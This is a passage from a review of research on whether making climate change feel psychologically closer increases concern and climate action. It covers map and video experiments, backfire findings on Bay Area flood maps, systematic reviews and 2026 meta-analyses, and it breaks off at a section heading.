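Other researchers looked for materials that would do more to change how distant climate change felt. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, used "departure dates", the dates after which the climate will be unlike anything in the historical record. Scientists led by the University of Hawaii at Mānoa had estimated such dates in 2013. Students in New York State and Singapore read a short description of how life would change in one of those two places after its departure date, which was given as 2020, 2047 or 2066. In the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*, Rickard explains that 2020 might seem the most motivating date because it was so close, but might also cause despair and helplessness.

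The dates did change how far away the damage felt in time. Keller and colleagues calculate that they accounted for about 6% of the variation in students' ratings, although the researchers did not check how far away it felt geographically. But in the University of Maine's *MPBN interviews Rickard about climate change communication study*, Rickard said that the message alone "didn't have much of an effect" on perceived risk or support for climate policy. American conservatives were an exception, and were most supportive after reading about New York in 2066. By contrast, Chu and Yang (2018) found in *Taking climate change here and now* that a near and familiar example narrowed the ideological gap in how people saw climate change. The conservative result needs a larger test, because only 193 of the students were in the United States, and dividing them among six scenarios and a control group left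 about 28 in each, including even fewer conservatives.

Descriptions of New York and Singapore also differ in more than distance. Americans may know more about New York, have relatives there or think it better able to protect itself. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018), in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, avoided this problem by using the same place for everyone, the Maldives, a low-lying island nation in the Indian Ocean. Their American participants scrolled across a computer map from the United States to the islands. The map was zoomed out for one group, which made the journey across the screen short, and zoomed in for the other, which made it long. Participants then judged how far away the Maldives were. In the second of two experiments, they also watched a video about the dangers climate change poses to the islands and summarised it in their own words.

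As intended, people who had made the short journey on the map judged the Maldives to be closer, with effect sizes of 0.45 among 240 people in the first experiment and 0.33 among 251 in the second. They also used more concrete language when they described the video, as construal-level theory predicts. But they were no more supportive of climate policy. Of all the experiments from these years, this one comes closest to separating the second assumption from the third, because it changed the felt distance without changing the danger.

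That conclusion has two limitations. An experiment with about 250 people can estimate a difference only to within about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so it could have missed a small benefit. The map also made a foreign country seem fewer miles away, which is different from making readers feel that climate change threatens them. A person may learn that the Maldives are nearer than she thought and still regard the flooding there as somebody else's problem. The result is strong evidence against the idea that geographical closeness alone is enough, but weaker evidence against closeness in the fuller sense that most communicators have in mind.

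### Whether distance and abstraction go together

Climate researchers had generally measured either how distant people felt or how abstractly they thought, and assumed that the other would match. *Climate Change From a Distance* reported two surveys and an experiment that measured both separately. To measure distance, the researchers had Australians rate how much they agreed with 18 statements, such as "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon". To measure abstraction, they used the Behavior Identification Form and a second test based on guesses. For instance, after reading that the average shower uses 62 litres of water, respondents chose the most and the least that a single shower might use. A wide range counted as a sign of abstract thinking.

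In the first survey, of 217 people, neither test of abstraction correlated with distance (0.02 for the form and no more than 0.01 for the guesses). The theory may not hold for climate change, but the two tests did not correlate with each other either, so at least one of them may not measure abstraction. Also, respondents were describing how they generally think about everyday actions, while the theory is about how they think about the particular thing that feels near or far.

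To address the second difficulty, the researchers surveyed another 216 people and added environmental actions to the form. Respondents could describe taking public transport, for example, as "catching a bus or train" or as "traveling in an energy efficient way". This time there was a correlation, but it ran opposite to the prediction, with people who chose more abstract descriptions of the environmental actions feeling closer to climate change (r = −0.32 between abstraction and distance). The wording is a likely explanation. Unlike the concrete descriptions, the abstract ones tended to mention an environmental purpose, so people who cared about the environment may have been more likely to pick them.

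In both surveys, distance was closely correlated with scepticism. The correlation was 0.79 in the first and 0.74 in the second, nearly as high as one would expect between two versions of the same questionnaire. After the researchers controlled for scepticism, political views and other answers, the link between closeness and willingness to give up time and money for the environment remained in the first survey but was no longer significant in the second. The link between closeness and support for costlier emissions targets disappeared in both. Most respondents did not see climate change as remote. The average was about 2.4 in one survey and 2.5 in the other, on a scale from 1 (closest) to 5 (most distant).

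In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 319 students in Perth to seven groups. Six groups watched a video in which rainfall over south-western Australia declined year by year on a map. The decline was the same each time, but the dates ran from 1944 to 2014, from 1980 to 2050 or from 2015 to 2085, so severe drought arrived either just before the study or 35 or 70 years after it. These students then answered questions about how rainfall was changing, which were meant to make them think concretely, or about why it was changing, which were meant to make them think abstractly. The seventh group saw no video. Everyone received ten one-dollar coins and could put any number in a locked box for a charity that restores natural habitats in the region. At the end, the experimenter offered each student a Fairtrade or an ordinary chocolate and secretly noted the choice.

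Students gave away $6.03 on average. Neither the dates nor the questions significantly affected donations, chocolates, or how distant climate change felt, so the donations cannot show whether closeness would have made students more generous. The students averaged 2.21 on the five-point scale, which left little distance to remove. All of them lived in the region on the map, so the place was near even when the drought was decades away. The researchers add that a drought dated 2014 may not have seemed alarming to people who were living in its supposed aftermath and found conditions normal.

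### A positive result and its materials

In *The Future is Now*, Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) randomly assigned 333 Australian residents to watch one of two videos, one designed to make climate change feel near and the other to make it feel distant. Unlike the null studies, this experiment found a difference: viewers of the near video were more concerned and more willing to reduce their own contribution to climate change. The videos differed from the materials in the null studies mainly in how many kinds of distance they covered.

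| Experiment | What differed between the versions | Change in felt distance | Policy support, intentions or donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brügger and colleagues, second experiment | Places named in a text | 0.20, not quite significant | No difference found |
| Rickard and colleagues | City and date in a short scenario | Date explained about 6% of the variation in felt time | Little difference overall |
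| Schuldt and colleagues | Scale of a map | 0.45 and 0.33, in place | No difference found |
| *Climate Change From a Distance* | Dates on a rainfall video, then "how" or "why" questions | None found | No difference found |
| Jones and colleagues | Time, place, people affected and certainty, in videos | 0.46 social, 0.35 place, 0.29 likelihood, 0.20 time (not significant) | Stronger intentions after the near video |

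The last row converts figures from Keller and colleagues into effect sizes. These show that the videos changed how physically distant climate change felt about as much as the map of the Maldives did, so a stronger effect on place cannot explain why only the videos worked. Jones and colleagues traced the difference in concern and intentions to changes in how certain climate change seemed and how much it seemed to affect people like the viewer. After they accounted for these, which video someone had watched made no further difference. Closeness in place and time, which local maps and early dates are meant to supply, did not help to explain the result.

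This fits the null studies quite well. In the study by Brügger, Morton and Dessai, both the near and far texts said that "most scientists" blame human activity and that crop yields "could" fall, and both gave projections for 2100. The near text placed the damage in East Anglia but didn't present it as more certain or sooner. Every version of the Perth video showed the students' own region, and the map experiment didn't change how certain the danger was or whom it would affect.

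The same finding makes it less clear that closeness caused the success. A video that makes climate change seem more certain is partly an argument that climate change is real, and the Australian surveys found that distance and scepticism are almost inseparable. The near video may have raised viewers' concern by persuading them, and a good argument about distant damage might have done the same. The researchers also did not randomly assign how certain viewers felt, so the evidence for the role of certainty has the same weakness as the evidence for the role of self-reported fear in the British experiments.

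Participants also only reported what they intended to do, which is weaker evidence than money put in a donation box. They answered shortly after watching a video, and some may have guessed its purpose. Every participant watched one of the two videos, so the comparison cannot show whether the near one raised concern or the distant one lowered it. If the whole difference came from the distant video lowering concern, a charity that presents climate change as neither near nor distant would gain nothing by adopting the near version.

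## Messages that lowered concern or divided parties, 2012 to 2019

A message backfires when it moves people, or some group among them, in the direction opposite to the one intended. Detecting a backfire requires a comparison group that saw no message, which the Australian video experiment lacked. Even when the average effect is null, as in the experiments on texts and maps, a message can have backfired in one group if another moved just as far in the intended direction.

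Someone who splits a sample by party, sex, age and belief will eventually find a group whose views moved the wrong way by chance. A claim that a message backfired in a subgroup should therefore rest on a reasonably large number of people in that subgroup, and preferably on a second study with the same result.

### Farmers in New York, Georgia and France

*Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) cites US polls in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether humans are the main cause of warming grew from 16 percentage points in 2003 to 29 in 2008. Hart and Nisbet expected each side to interpret the same news story in a way that suited its existing view, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If a story's victims seem unlike her, a reluctant reader can easily decide that the problem is theirs.

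To test this, Hart and Nisbet recruited 240 adults at a shopping mall in rural upstate New York and gave each a $5 gift card. A third read nothing. The rest read an invented news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors, with the names and photographs of eight farmers. Half of these readers were told that the farmers lived in upstate New York, and the other half that they lived in the state of Georgia or in France. Every version used the same photographs, so the farmers' faces could not explain any difference. Participants then rated three statements about climate policy, such as that the government should immediately raise taxes on industries with high emissions. Total scores could range from 3 to 21.

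Neither story changed average support for climate policy, but the stories widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Participants had placed themselves on a scale from strong Democrat (0) to strong Republican (6). The published regression coefficients imply roughly the following differences in policy support from the group that read nothing, in standard deviations.

| Where the farmers lived | Democratic side (0.7 on the scale) | Average participant (2.6) | Republican side (4.5) |
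|---|---|---|---|
| Upstate New York | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Georgia or France | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The story about distant farmers lowered Republican support, while the one about local farmers hardly changed it. Hart and Nisbet are not quite consistent about this. In their results, they report a significant drop among Republicans without separating the two stories, but in their discussion they describe Republicans who read about local farmers as "unmoved". They also call the influence of party on responses to the local story marginal in the text but mark it as significant in a table. Support among Republicans who read the local story fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so "unmoved" seems the better description.

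Citing this experiment as evidence that closeness backfires therefore reverses its finding. Hart and Nisbet advised communicators to include local effects to lower the risk of a boomerang effect among conservatives. The Sightline Institute, which had told its readers to stop talking about polar bears, welcomed the study as further support for that advice.

This evidence is weak, though. If the answers about party followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants leaned Republican, or around 25 in each group. Comparing two groups of that size leaves an uncertainty of more than half a standard deviation either way. The regression uses the data more efficiently by fitting a straight line through everyone's answers, but its estimate for Republicans then depends partly on how Democrats answered. Letting the effect of the stories vary with party explained only an additional 2.2% of the variation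 in support. Hart and Nisbet also urge caution because they ran a single study, the health risks in it are mostly curable, and it measured policy opinions rather than behaviour.

The data also allow a rough test of the explanation. Readers rated how much they identified with the farmers on a scale from 4 to 28. The coefficients imply that people on the Republican side identified about 3 points less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, while people on the Democratic side identified nearly 4 points more with the distant ones. But each point of identification was associated with only 0.109 points of policy support, so a 3-point drop corresponds to about 0.3 points of support, or 0.07 standard deviations. The gap in support between the two stories among Republicans was about 0.3 standard deviations, so something other than identification must account for most of it. Even the 0.07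 may not be an effect of identification, since people who already favour climate policy may find it easier to sympathise with the victims.

Chu and Yang's *Taking climate change here and now* also found that nearby examples divide people less along ideological lines. Its survey experiment included 1,086 adults, so its result carries more weight than the contrary one from 193 American students.

However, people's environmental values and broader cultural outlook still influenced their support for policies and their environmental action, whichever version they had read. The near example brought people closer to agreement on what is happening to the climate, which is easier than getting them to agree on what to do about it. A narrower gap is what a campaigner wants if conservatives have become more concerned, but the gap would also narrow if liberals had become less concerned. Because the near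 example was also the familiar one, the experiment cannot separate the effect of closeness from that of familiarity.

### Flood maps in the San Francisco Bay Area

An experiment on sea-level rise offers a better candidate for a near message that backfires. Matto Mildenberger, Mark Lubell and Michelle Hummel published it in 2019 as "Personalized risk messaging can reduce climate concerns". They surveyed 2,201 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and randomly chose some to receive a map of projected flooding in their own zip code. The others received no map. One of the maps showed zip code 94403 after one metre of sea-level rise.

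Unlike the Britons surveyed in 2010 or the students in Perth, these residents saw the threat as distant. The 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*, a policy brief on the experiment, reports that most of them believed sea-level rise would not harm them personally and would do the most harm to future generations and developing countries. UC Davis' *Citizen Perceptions of Sea-Level Rise*, a brief on a household survey in the same region, also notes that many people regard sea-level rise as a "slow moving natural disaster". The first of the three assumptions therefore held, so the advice to proximise had a fair chance of working.

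The maps nevertheless lowered concern about sea-level rise. The drop was concentrated among people who accept climate science, the group one would expect to be easiest to convince. It was smaller in zip codes projected to have extreme flooding, but many people whose zip codes face some flooding also became less concerned. The brief gives no effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the change but not whether it was large enough to matter to a city planner.

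Residents who saw a map were less concerned but no less willing to pay for adaptation to climate change. This is probably why Keller and colleagues, in a sentence about behaviour and policy support, cite the experiment as an example of no change, which is accurate for willingness to pay. The two outcomes can differ because a resident may learn from the map that her own house will stay dry and still want the city to protect the road to the hospital. Which outcome matters more depends on the communicator's purpose. A city that needs votes for a sea wall can accept lower personal concern, but one that needs households to move their boilers upstairs may not be able to.

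### How a precise map can reassure

The simplest explanation is that the map corrected an exaggerated fear. Suppose 100 households share a zip code and each believes it has a 20% chance of being flooded. The map shows 10 of the houses under water and the other 90 dry, so the 10 households raise their estimates to 90% and the 90 lower theirs to 2%. The average estimate falls from 20% to 10.8%, even though every household with reason to worry is now more worried. A vague warning that "the Bay Area will flood" would have left all 100 households at 20%. If they had started at 5%, the same map would have raised the average.

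If this is what happened in the Bay Area, "backfire" is a slightly unfair word for it. The maps would have failed only if the goal was to raise concern, since most residents would have ended up with a more accurate idea of their own risk. This explanation fits the smaller drop in zip codes with extreme flooding. It also fits the drop among people who accept climate science, who presumably had more fear to correct. It fits less easily with the fact that most residents did not expect to be harmed, although people who expect no harm can still have a small worry that a map removes.

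People whose homes face future flooding provide a better test, because an accurate map should make them more concerned. A map of a whole zip code is not ideal for this, since readers may have trouble finding their homes on it. In a 2024 follow-up, *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues marked each respondent's address on the map. Even people who faced future flooding could become less concerned, which is hard to explain if maps only reassure people whose homes are safe.

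The maps showed projections for the distant future, so a homeowner who had vaguely feared a flood within a few years might have felt relieved to see it placed decades away. The map would then have made the flood seem closer in space but further away in time. Construal-level theory treats the four kinds of psychological distance as linked, but a message can easily reduce one while increasing another, and here the added distance in time may have mattered more.

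The Bay Area researchers suggest another explanation, that a map seen from above narrows people's attention. People check whether the water reaches their property and stop thinking about what flooding would do to public infrastructure and the local economy. The follow-up supports this to some extent, because coastal residents became more worried when they learned how sea-level rise would affect their daily commute. But information about a commute differs from a flood map in several ways. People commute every working day, and flooding can disrupt the trip even for those who live on high ground. The comparison is therefore a good case for telling people about their commute, but it doesn't establish what was wrong with the maps. It also counts against any general claim that messages about nearby effects backfire, since the commute is a close part of people's daily lives.

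Mildenberger told the Coast Reporter, in *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change*, that the first experiment had left it unclear what was going on and how widespread the reaction was outside the famously progressive Bay Area. The follow-up had more than 1,000 participants in several coastal areas, and according to the article the maps backfired among sceptics as well as progressives. This second test supported the general finding, though an overlapping team ran it, but gave less support to the narrower finding that the drop was concentrated among people who accept climate science.

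Not all flood maps reassure people. Houston et al. found only two earlier studies that had directly tested whether such maps change people's awareness of flood risk. In one, from 1980, the maps made no difference. In the other, from 2017, college students thought the risk was greater after using an interactive map of sea-level rise. Students looking at a coast in general may read a map differently from homeowners looking for their own street.

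### Drought in California

Keller and colleagues cite a different experiment as their example of a nearer message that reduced climate action or policy support. Halperin and Walton (2015) described its design at a conference, in *The Response of Different Audiences to Place-based Communication*, three years before the full article appeared. They were interested in extreme event attribution, which estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular drought or storm, because it can connect climate change to something people are living through. Over 600 Californians read about the role of climate change in the state's drought, about climate change and droughts worldwide, or nothing. The researchers measured how willing each person was to limit climate change and to adapt to it. They also sorted participants by their existing beliefs into the "Six Americas", a scheme that runs from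 people alarmed about climate change to people who dismiss it.

The design splits 600 people into 18 groups, one for each combination of three versions and six audiences. If they divide evenly, each group has about 33 people, and a difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about half a standard deviation either way. Comparing the local text with no text in six audiences, on two outcomes, also means 12 comparisons. If the text had no effect on anyone and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one significant result.

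Keller and colleagues mention the experiment only briefly, in a list of conflicting results, and do not give the size of the drop or the audience in which it occurred. The citation is a reason to take the possibility of a backfire seriously, but it is weak evidence on its own. Halperin and Walton wanted to find out when, and for which audiences, local messages might change behaviour, and did not present their work as a case against such messages.

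### Party loyalty and fear

The motivated reasoning that Hart and Nisbet describe is often called identity-protective when the motive is loyalty to a group. A Republican whose friends all think climate change is exaggerated has something to lose by agreeing with a news story about it, and little to gain, since her opinion alone will not change the climate. This would explain why Republicans resisted the story about distant farmers. It also fits a study of flood maps in Florida that Palm and Bolsen describe in *‘Sea-level rise won’t affect my house’*. The maps did not change coastal residents' beliefs about whether their own homes were at risk, and Republicans reacted to them most negatively.

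Party loyalty cannot explain the Bay Area result, because the people who lost concern there were mainly those who already accepted climate science and so had no sceptical identity to defend. The party-loyalty explanation is also little help to a communicator choosing between distant and local messages, because it can account for a backfire from either. A reluctant reader may find faraway victims easier to dismiss, as Hart and Nisbet predicted, but a threat to her own town might give her a stronger reason to argue back.

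Brügger and colleagues warned in 2015 about fear without a remedy. If people play down a threat because they can do nothing about it, concern should drop most among those who face the worst of it. In the Bay Area, however, it dropped less in the zip codes with extreme flooding. The news about commutes is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because drivers can do very little about a flooded highway, yet hearing about it made people more worried.

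Research on frightening messages in general has found similar results. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite a 2015 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments, in which fear changed attitudes in the intended direction, especially when the message included efficacy information (what people can do and whether it would help). On that evidence, leaving out the remedy usually weakens a frightening message but doesn't make it backfire. An average over many topics could still hide particular audiences who respond by avoiding the subject. To find them, researchers would have to randomly assign both the threat and the remedy, and measure fear during the experiment.

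Closeness can help when the message is about something the reader can do. Nobel and Hiscox (2026), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, ran a field experiment with 12,985 Australian homeowners in areas prone to wildfires. Homeowners whose messages included local details, such as the name of their suburb, were twice as likely to look for further information. But local details may have no effect in messages about cutting emissions, because cutting emissions mostly benefits other people, while preparing a house for a fire protects the person who does the work.

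## Systematic reviews and a meta-analysis, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of experiments on near and distant climate messages, and a communicator could find one to support almost any advice. Several teams therefore conducted systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers set the rules for which studies qualify and then search databases for all of them, so they cannot pick only the ones they remember or agree with.

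In the same year, Brügger published a critique of construal-level theory as a framework for this research. According to Keller and colleagues, his main objection, which Wang and colleagues share, was that climate researchers often misapply the theory. It describes passing feelings of distance, but they use it to explain beliefs that people may have held for years, such as when climate change will reach their town.

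Brügger suggested drawing on other theories as well. Keller and colleagues mention one candidate, Bayesian updating, in which people revise a belief in proportion to the strength of new evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that serious damage will reach her town within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. She then reads a leaflet with evidence that is twice as likely if the damage is coming within that time as if it is not. Her odds double to 2 to 9, a chance of about 18%. She has taken the leaflet seriously but still thinks the damage probably won't arrive within ten years. If felt distance is a belief of this kind, a single message will usually change it only a little.

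### What the 84 studies measured

For their 2022 review, Keller and colleagues searched three databases and found 870 records, of which 53 reported new data on the psychological distance of climate change. Reference lists and later searches, up to April 2021, brought the total to 73 records containing 84 studies. Of the studies, 51 were experiments, 25 used questionnaires, and eight analysed interviews, workshops or written texts. The reviewers described the results without averaging them because they did not think the studies were comparable.

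The questionnaires show why. Just under half covered all four kinds of distance, and more than half of the studies combined several kinds into a single score. Combining them makes sense if the distances rise and fall together, as construal-level theory claims, but for climate change they often don't. British pupils aged 10 to 12, who wrote questions for a panel of experts, tended to place present damage far away and future damage closer to home. On a scale from 1 (near) to 5 (far), a person who thinks this way might rate climate change 1 for time and 5 for place if she has today's floods abroad in mind, or the reverse if she is thinking of her own town in 2070. Her average would be 3 in both cases.

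People's answers also varied with where they lived. Farmers in Ghana and Puerto Rico and policy advisers in southern Africa felt close to the effects, while participants in Germany, Iran and Israel felt further away. Communicators who assume their audience sees climate change as remote are therefore more likely to be right in some countries than in others.

Even where perceived closeness is associated with support for climate policy, that support may not extend to personal sacrifices. Keller and colleagues describe Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's surveys of more than 9,000 people in Germany and the United States. People who thought climate change was already a serious problem were more supportive of climate policy in general, but no more supportive of measures against meat and fossil-fuel cars that would require sacrifices from them.

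The experiments differed as much as the questionnaires. "Near" meant the reader's own community in one experiment and the reader's whole country in another. The "distant future" began ten years ahead in one and at the end of the century in another, so a date that counted as near in one experiment could count as distant in another. Among the experiments that described near or distant damage, 23 checked whether the message had changed felt distance or abstraction. In 13 of these, the message changed everything it was meant to change, and in seven it changed some of it. Of the 51 experiments, 45 took place in Western countries.

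Eight experiments, like the one with the map of the Maldives, kept the damage the same and changed only how far away it seemed. In three of them, students marked the current year on a timeline that ended in either 2025 or 2085. A given future year looked closer to the present on the timeline ending in 2085, and it then felt closer to the students who had used that timeline. These methods changed felt distance fairly reliably, but only the distance to one year or one country, which is narrower than a person's view of climate change.

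Some experiments found stronger intentions to act after the near version, but only three of those also showed that it changed how distant climate change felt. Most of the experiments that Keller and colleagues cite on policy support found no difference, while two found more support in the near condition and two found more in the distant condition.

Keller and colleagues concluded that construal-level theory could not unify these findings and proposed splitting felt distance into two parts. The first is where and when a person believes the damage will occur, and the second is how much that place or time matters to that person. A Londoner with a sister in Dhaka knows that Bangladesh is some 8,000 kilometres away and may still feel that a flood there is close. A leaflet can correct readers' beliefs about where floods happen, but it can hardly give them a personal tie to those places.

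### Counting polls, surveys and experiments

In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), the University of Groningen psychologists van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence for each step of the usual advice. They examined opinion polls, correlational studies and experiments, and communication guidelines from governments and charities. They found little evidence that distance is a major barrier to climate action.

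*Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports polls on whether people see climate change as remote at all. In 12 of the 27 polls, a consistent majority believed that climate change was already happening, or would happen within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In the United States, where scepticism is common, more than 60% expected climate change to harm people in their country.

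Twelve out of 27 is less than half, but the questions differed between polls. In two of them, from 2019 and 2021, about 100,000 people in 121 countries judged how serious climate change was for their country, and 41% called it very serious. Seriousness is a poor measure of distance, since a person can expect mild effects tomorrow or terrible ones in 2090. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday lives, while in a British poll only 21% said it had already affected them significantly. Someone who had only noticed a hotter summer could say yes to the first question but perhaps not to the second.

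People can also see climate change as present and still expect others to bear the worst of it. *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions*, by researchers at the University of Gothenburg, pooled studies of this tendency. According to a Croatian news report, Dnevnik.hr's *Većina misli da se to događa nekome drugome*, the 83 studies covered more than 70,000 people in 17 countries, and 65% of participants rated their own risk below that of others. The difference was largest among Europeans and when people compared themselves with a broad group such as humanity. The only two studies that did not find this difference were of farmers in China and South Korea who had felt the effects of climate change directly.

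Both findings can be true. A woman in Gothenburg who rates her own risk at 6 out of 10 and humanity's at 8 sees climate change as a real threat to herself and a worse one to others. She may also be right, and the researchers stress that their studies did not measure actual risk. Among people like her, the distance left for a proximising message to reduce is mostly social, since they already believe that climate change has begun.

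Van Valkengoed told Grist, an American environmental magazine, that the mistaken idea that the public sees climate change as distant could help explain why people underestimate how much others care about it. If action looks unpopular, activists may find it harder to organise and politicians may hesitate to legislate. She and her colleagues recommend that communicators build on many people's existing view that climate change is happening here and now.

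The Groningen team counted how many studies linked closeness to action. Nine of 26 correlational studies found that people who felt closer to climate change did more about it or were more willing to act. The others found no link, mixed results or the opposite. Of 30 experiments, 25 failed to show that reducing distance raised climate action.

Counting significant results in this way gives a study of 80 students the same weight as a study of 2,000 adults, and it treats a result that narrowly misses significance as a failure. Suppose near messages raise action by 0.14 standard deviations, and 30 teams each test this with 100 people per version of the message. Each team would have only about a 17% chance of a significant result. On average, five would report success and 25 would report failure, the same count as in the review, even though the message would have worked in all 30 studies.

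The count rules out a large benefit. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, about 28 of the 30 teams would have found it. The count fits a small benefit better than no effect, because with no effect, chance would produce a significant benefit less than once in 30 experiments. But researchers may leave null results unpublished, or measure several outcomes and emphasise the one that worked, and either practice could explain the extra successes. Choosing between a small benefit and none requires combining the effect sizes.

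### The pooled estimates of 2026

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, did this in two meta-analyses, one of correlational studies and one of experiments. They preregistered both, recording their analysis plans beforehand, which makes it harder to adjust the method to get a desired result. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies, so an experiment with thousands of people counts for more than one with 80.

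| | Correlational studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 40 | 34 |
| Effect sizes taken from them | 82 | 84 |
| Participants | 36,305 | 57,855 |
| Pooled correlation (r) | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Shared variance (r²) | 5.8% | 0.09% |
| Roughly equivalent d | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Variation between studies | High | Moderate to high |

The signs differ only because the figures measure different things. The survey correlation is negative because people who felt more distant acted less. The experimental figure is the effect of messages meant to reduce distance, and it is positive because those messages raised action slightly.

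Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that has a straight-line relationship with variation in the other. In the surveys, about 6% (0.24 × 0.24) of the variation in climate action between people goes with how distant they feel climate change is, compared with less than a tenth of 1% in the experiments. Squaring exaggerates this contrast, because the survey correlation is eight times the experimental one but its square is 64 times as large. The figure for d is more useful to a communicator. If 1,000 people read the near message and another 1,000 read the comparison message, a d of 0.06 means that about 512 of those who read the near message would score above the overall average for climate action, compared with 488 of the others. If changing the message costs nothing, a difference of 24 people in 1,000 might be worth having, but it is far smaller than the effect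 promised in the handbooks.

The survey correlation of −0.24 looks surprising next to the Groningen review, which counted nine of 26 studies as support. A survey of 300 people would detect a correlation of that size about 99 times in 100, so small samples cannot explain why the other 17 studies did not qualify. The reason may be what a reviewer counts as support. In the British survey of 2010, greater distance was linked to less readiness to save energy on four measures and slightly more on one, with no link on the sixth. A strict reviewer would call that mixed, while a meta-analyst would combine the coefficients and get a negative average. Reynolds notes that several studies in the Groningen review had mixed results of this kind.

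Langlais and colleagues also tested for publication bias. Such tests often check whether small studies show larger effects than large studies. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so this pattern will appear if small null studies go unpublished. The tests did not change the conclusions, and publication status did not help explain the differences in results.

Those differences, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity, are too large to ignore. An average of 0.03 could mean that every message works very slightly, or that some work well and others reduce action. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.08 around that average, a figure invented for illustration, about a fifth of the messages would have an effect above 0.10 and about a third would reduce action. The flood maps of the Bay Area and the videos of Jones and colleagues could both belong to such a collection.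 Heterogeneity also makes the average less precise than the total of 57,855 participants suggests, because precision depends on how many different messages researchers have tried as well as on how many people saw them.

Langlais and colleagues compared the studies by several features chosen in advance to find out why some had stronger results. Experiments that reduced several kinds of distance had larger effects than those that reduced one, which fits the success of the Australian videos. The date of the data made no measurable difference, so there is no sign that messages that reduce distance have become more effective as damage has become more visible. The population's vulnerability to climate change and the study's risk of bias also made no measurable difference. However, with only 34 experiments, these comparisons can easily miss a moderate difference.

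The most hopeful result for proximising came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. It suggested that, under the best conditions, the correlation between messages and personal intentions could exceed 0.10. That corresponds to a d of about 0.2, which is still small, and choosing the best combination of conditions after the fact tends to overstate the effect. Because people often fail to do what they intend, Langlais and colleagues recommend combining near messages with techniques that target behaviour directly.

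### Why the surveys and the experiments disagree

Scepticism alone could produce the survey result. It had a correlation of 0.79 with distance in the first of the Australian surveys. If it also had a correlation of −0.30 with climate action, a plausible but invented figure, and distance had no influence on action, distance and action would still have a correlation of 0.79 × −0.30, or −0.24, which is the same as the pooled figure.

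One comparison in the meta-analysis fits this explanation. Closeness was linked more strongly to cutting emissions than to adapting to climate change. If closeness itself motivated people, one might expect the reverse, since a homeowner who feels a wildfire is close has an obvious reason to clear her gutters. A sceptic sees no point in cutting emissions but may clear his gutters as carefully as anyone, because wildfires threaten his house whatever their cause.

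Acting on climate change may also make it feel closer. If a man joins a local flood group because a friend asked him to, he will soon know which streets flooded last winter, and climate change may feel closer to him as a result.

Weak messages could also produce the gap between the two pooled figures, so the gap does not prove that the correlation is misleading. If the whole survey correlation of 0.24 is causal, the expected effect of a message on action can be calculated from its effect on felt distance. A text that reduces felt distance by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the second experiment by Brügger, Morton and Dessai, has a correlation of about 0.10 with felt distance, so its expected correlation with action is 0.10 × 0.24, or 0.024. For the more effective of the two map experiments, with a d of 0.45, the same calculation gives about 0.05. The pooled result of 0.03 lies between these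 values, which is about what one would expect if closeness mattered as much as the surveys suggest and messages barely changed it.

There is good evidence that messages barely change how distant climate change feels. In *“Going the distance”?* (2024), Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues observed that attempts to reduce this distance often have little effect. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, found that presenting the problem as closer in time or socially had inconsistent effects on it. Even so, a short message can have an effect. Le Placoteux's *Action climatique* reports on a University of Geneva review of 71 studies and 15 ways of encouraging climate action, in which appeals to emotion worked better than scientific facts. Tobias Brosch, who directs the laboratory behind the review, says that such strategies can have a positive effect even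 when people see a message only once.

A near message can also have two effects that cancel out. Keller and colleagues describe a further analysis, in Brügger's 2013 thesis, of the experiment with texts about places in Britain and abroad. The near text made people see more risk, which made them readier to act. But people also disliked it more, and those who disliked it saw less risk and were less ready to act. Brügger did not randomly assign the dislike, so the analysis shows only that this pattern is possible. If it is common, stronger messages may not help, because a stronger message about nearby damage may be more unpleasant to read.

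To tell these explanations apart, researchers need messages that greatly change how close climate change feels. The best example in the tables of Keller and colleagues is a 2020 experiment in which Loy and Spence gave 508 people in Britain a text about either near or distant effects. The two versions differed by 0.87 standard deviations in how geographically distant climate change as a whole felt, and by 0.47 in how socially distant it felt. The near text made the subject seem more relevant, but the tables list no significant effect on intentions or on how people said they would divide a budget. This is weaker evidence against closeness as a motive than it may seem, because the experiment was small for the effect it was likely to find. If the survey correlation were entirely causal, even the larger shift would be expected to change action by a d of only about 0.19. Loy and Spence had about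 250 people per version and would have needed about 420 per version for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

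## Large trials and stronger interventions, 2024 to 2026

Langlais and colleagues tried a new method in *“Going the distance”?* because earlier messages had often failed to make climate change feel closer. Other teams replaced short texts and videos with tasks in which people imagined, planned or wrote something. Some of these tasks worked better than most of the earlier messages, mainly at changing people's beliefs or stated intentions.

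### Eleven tasks in 63 countries

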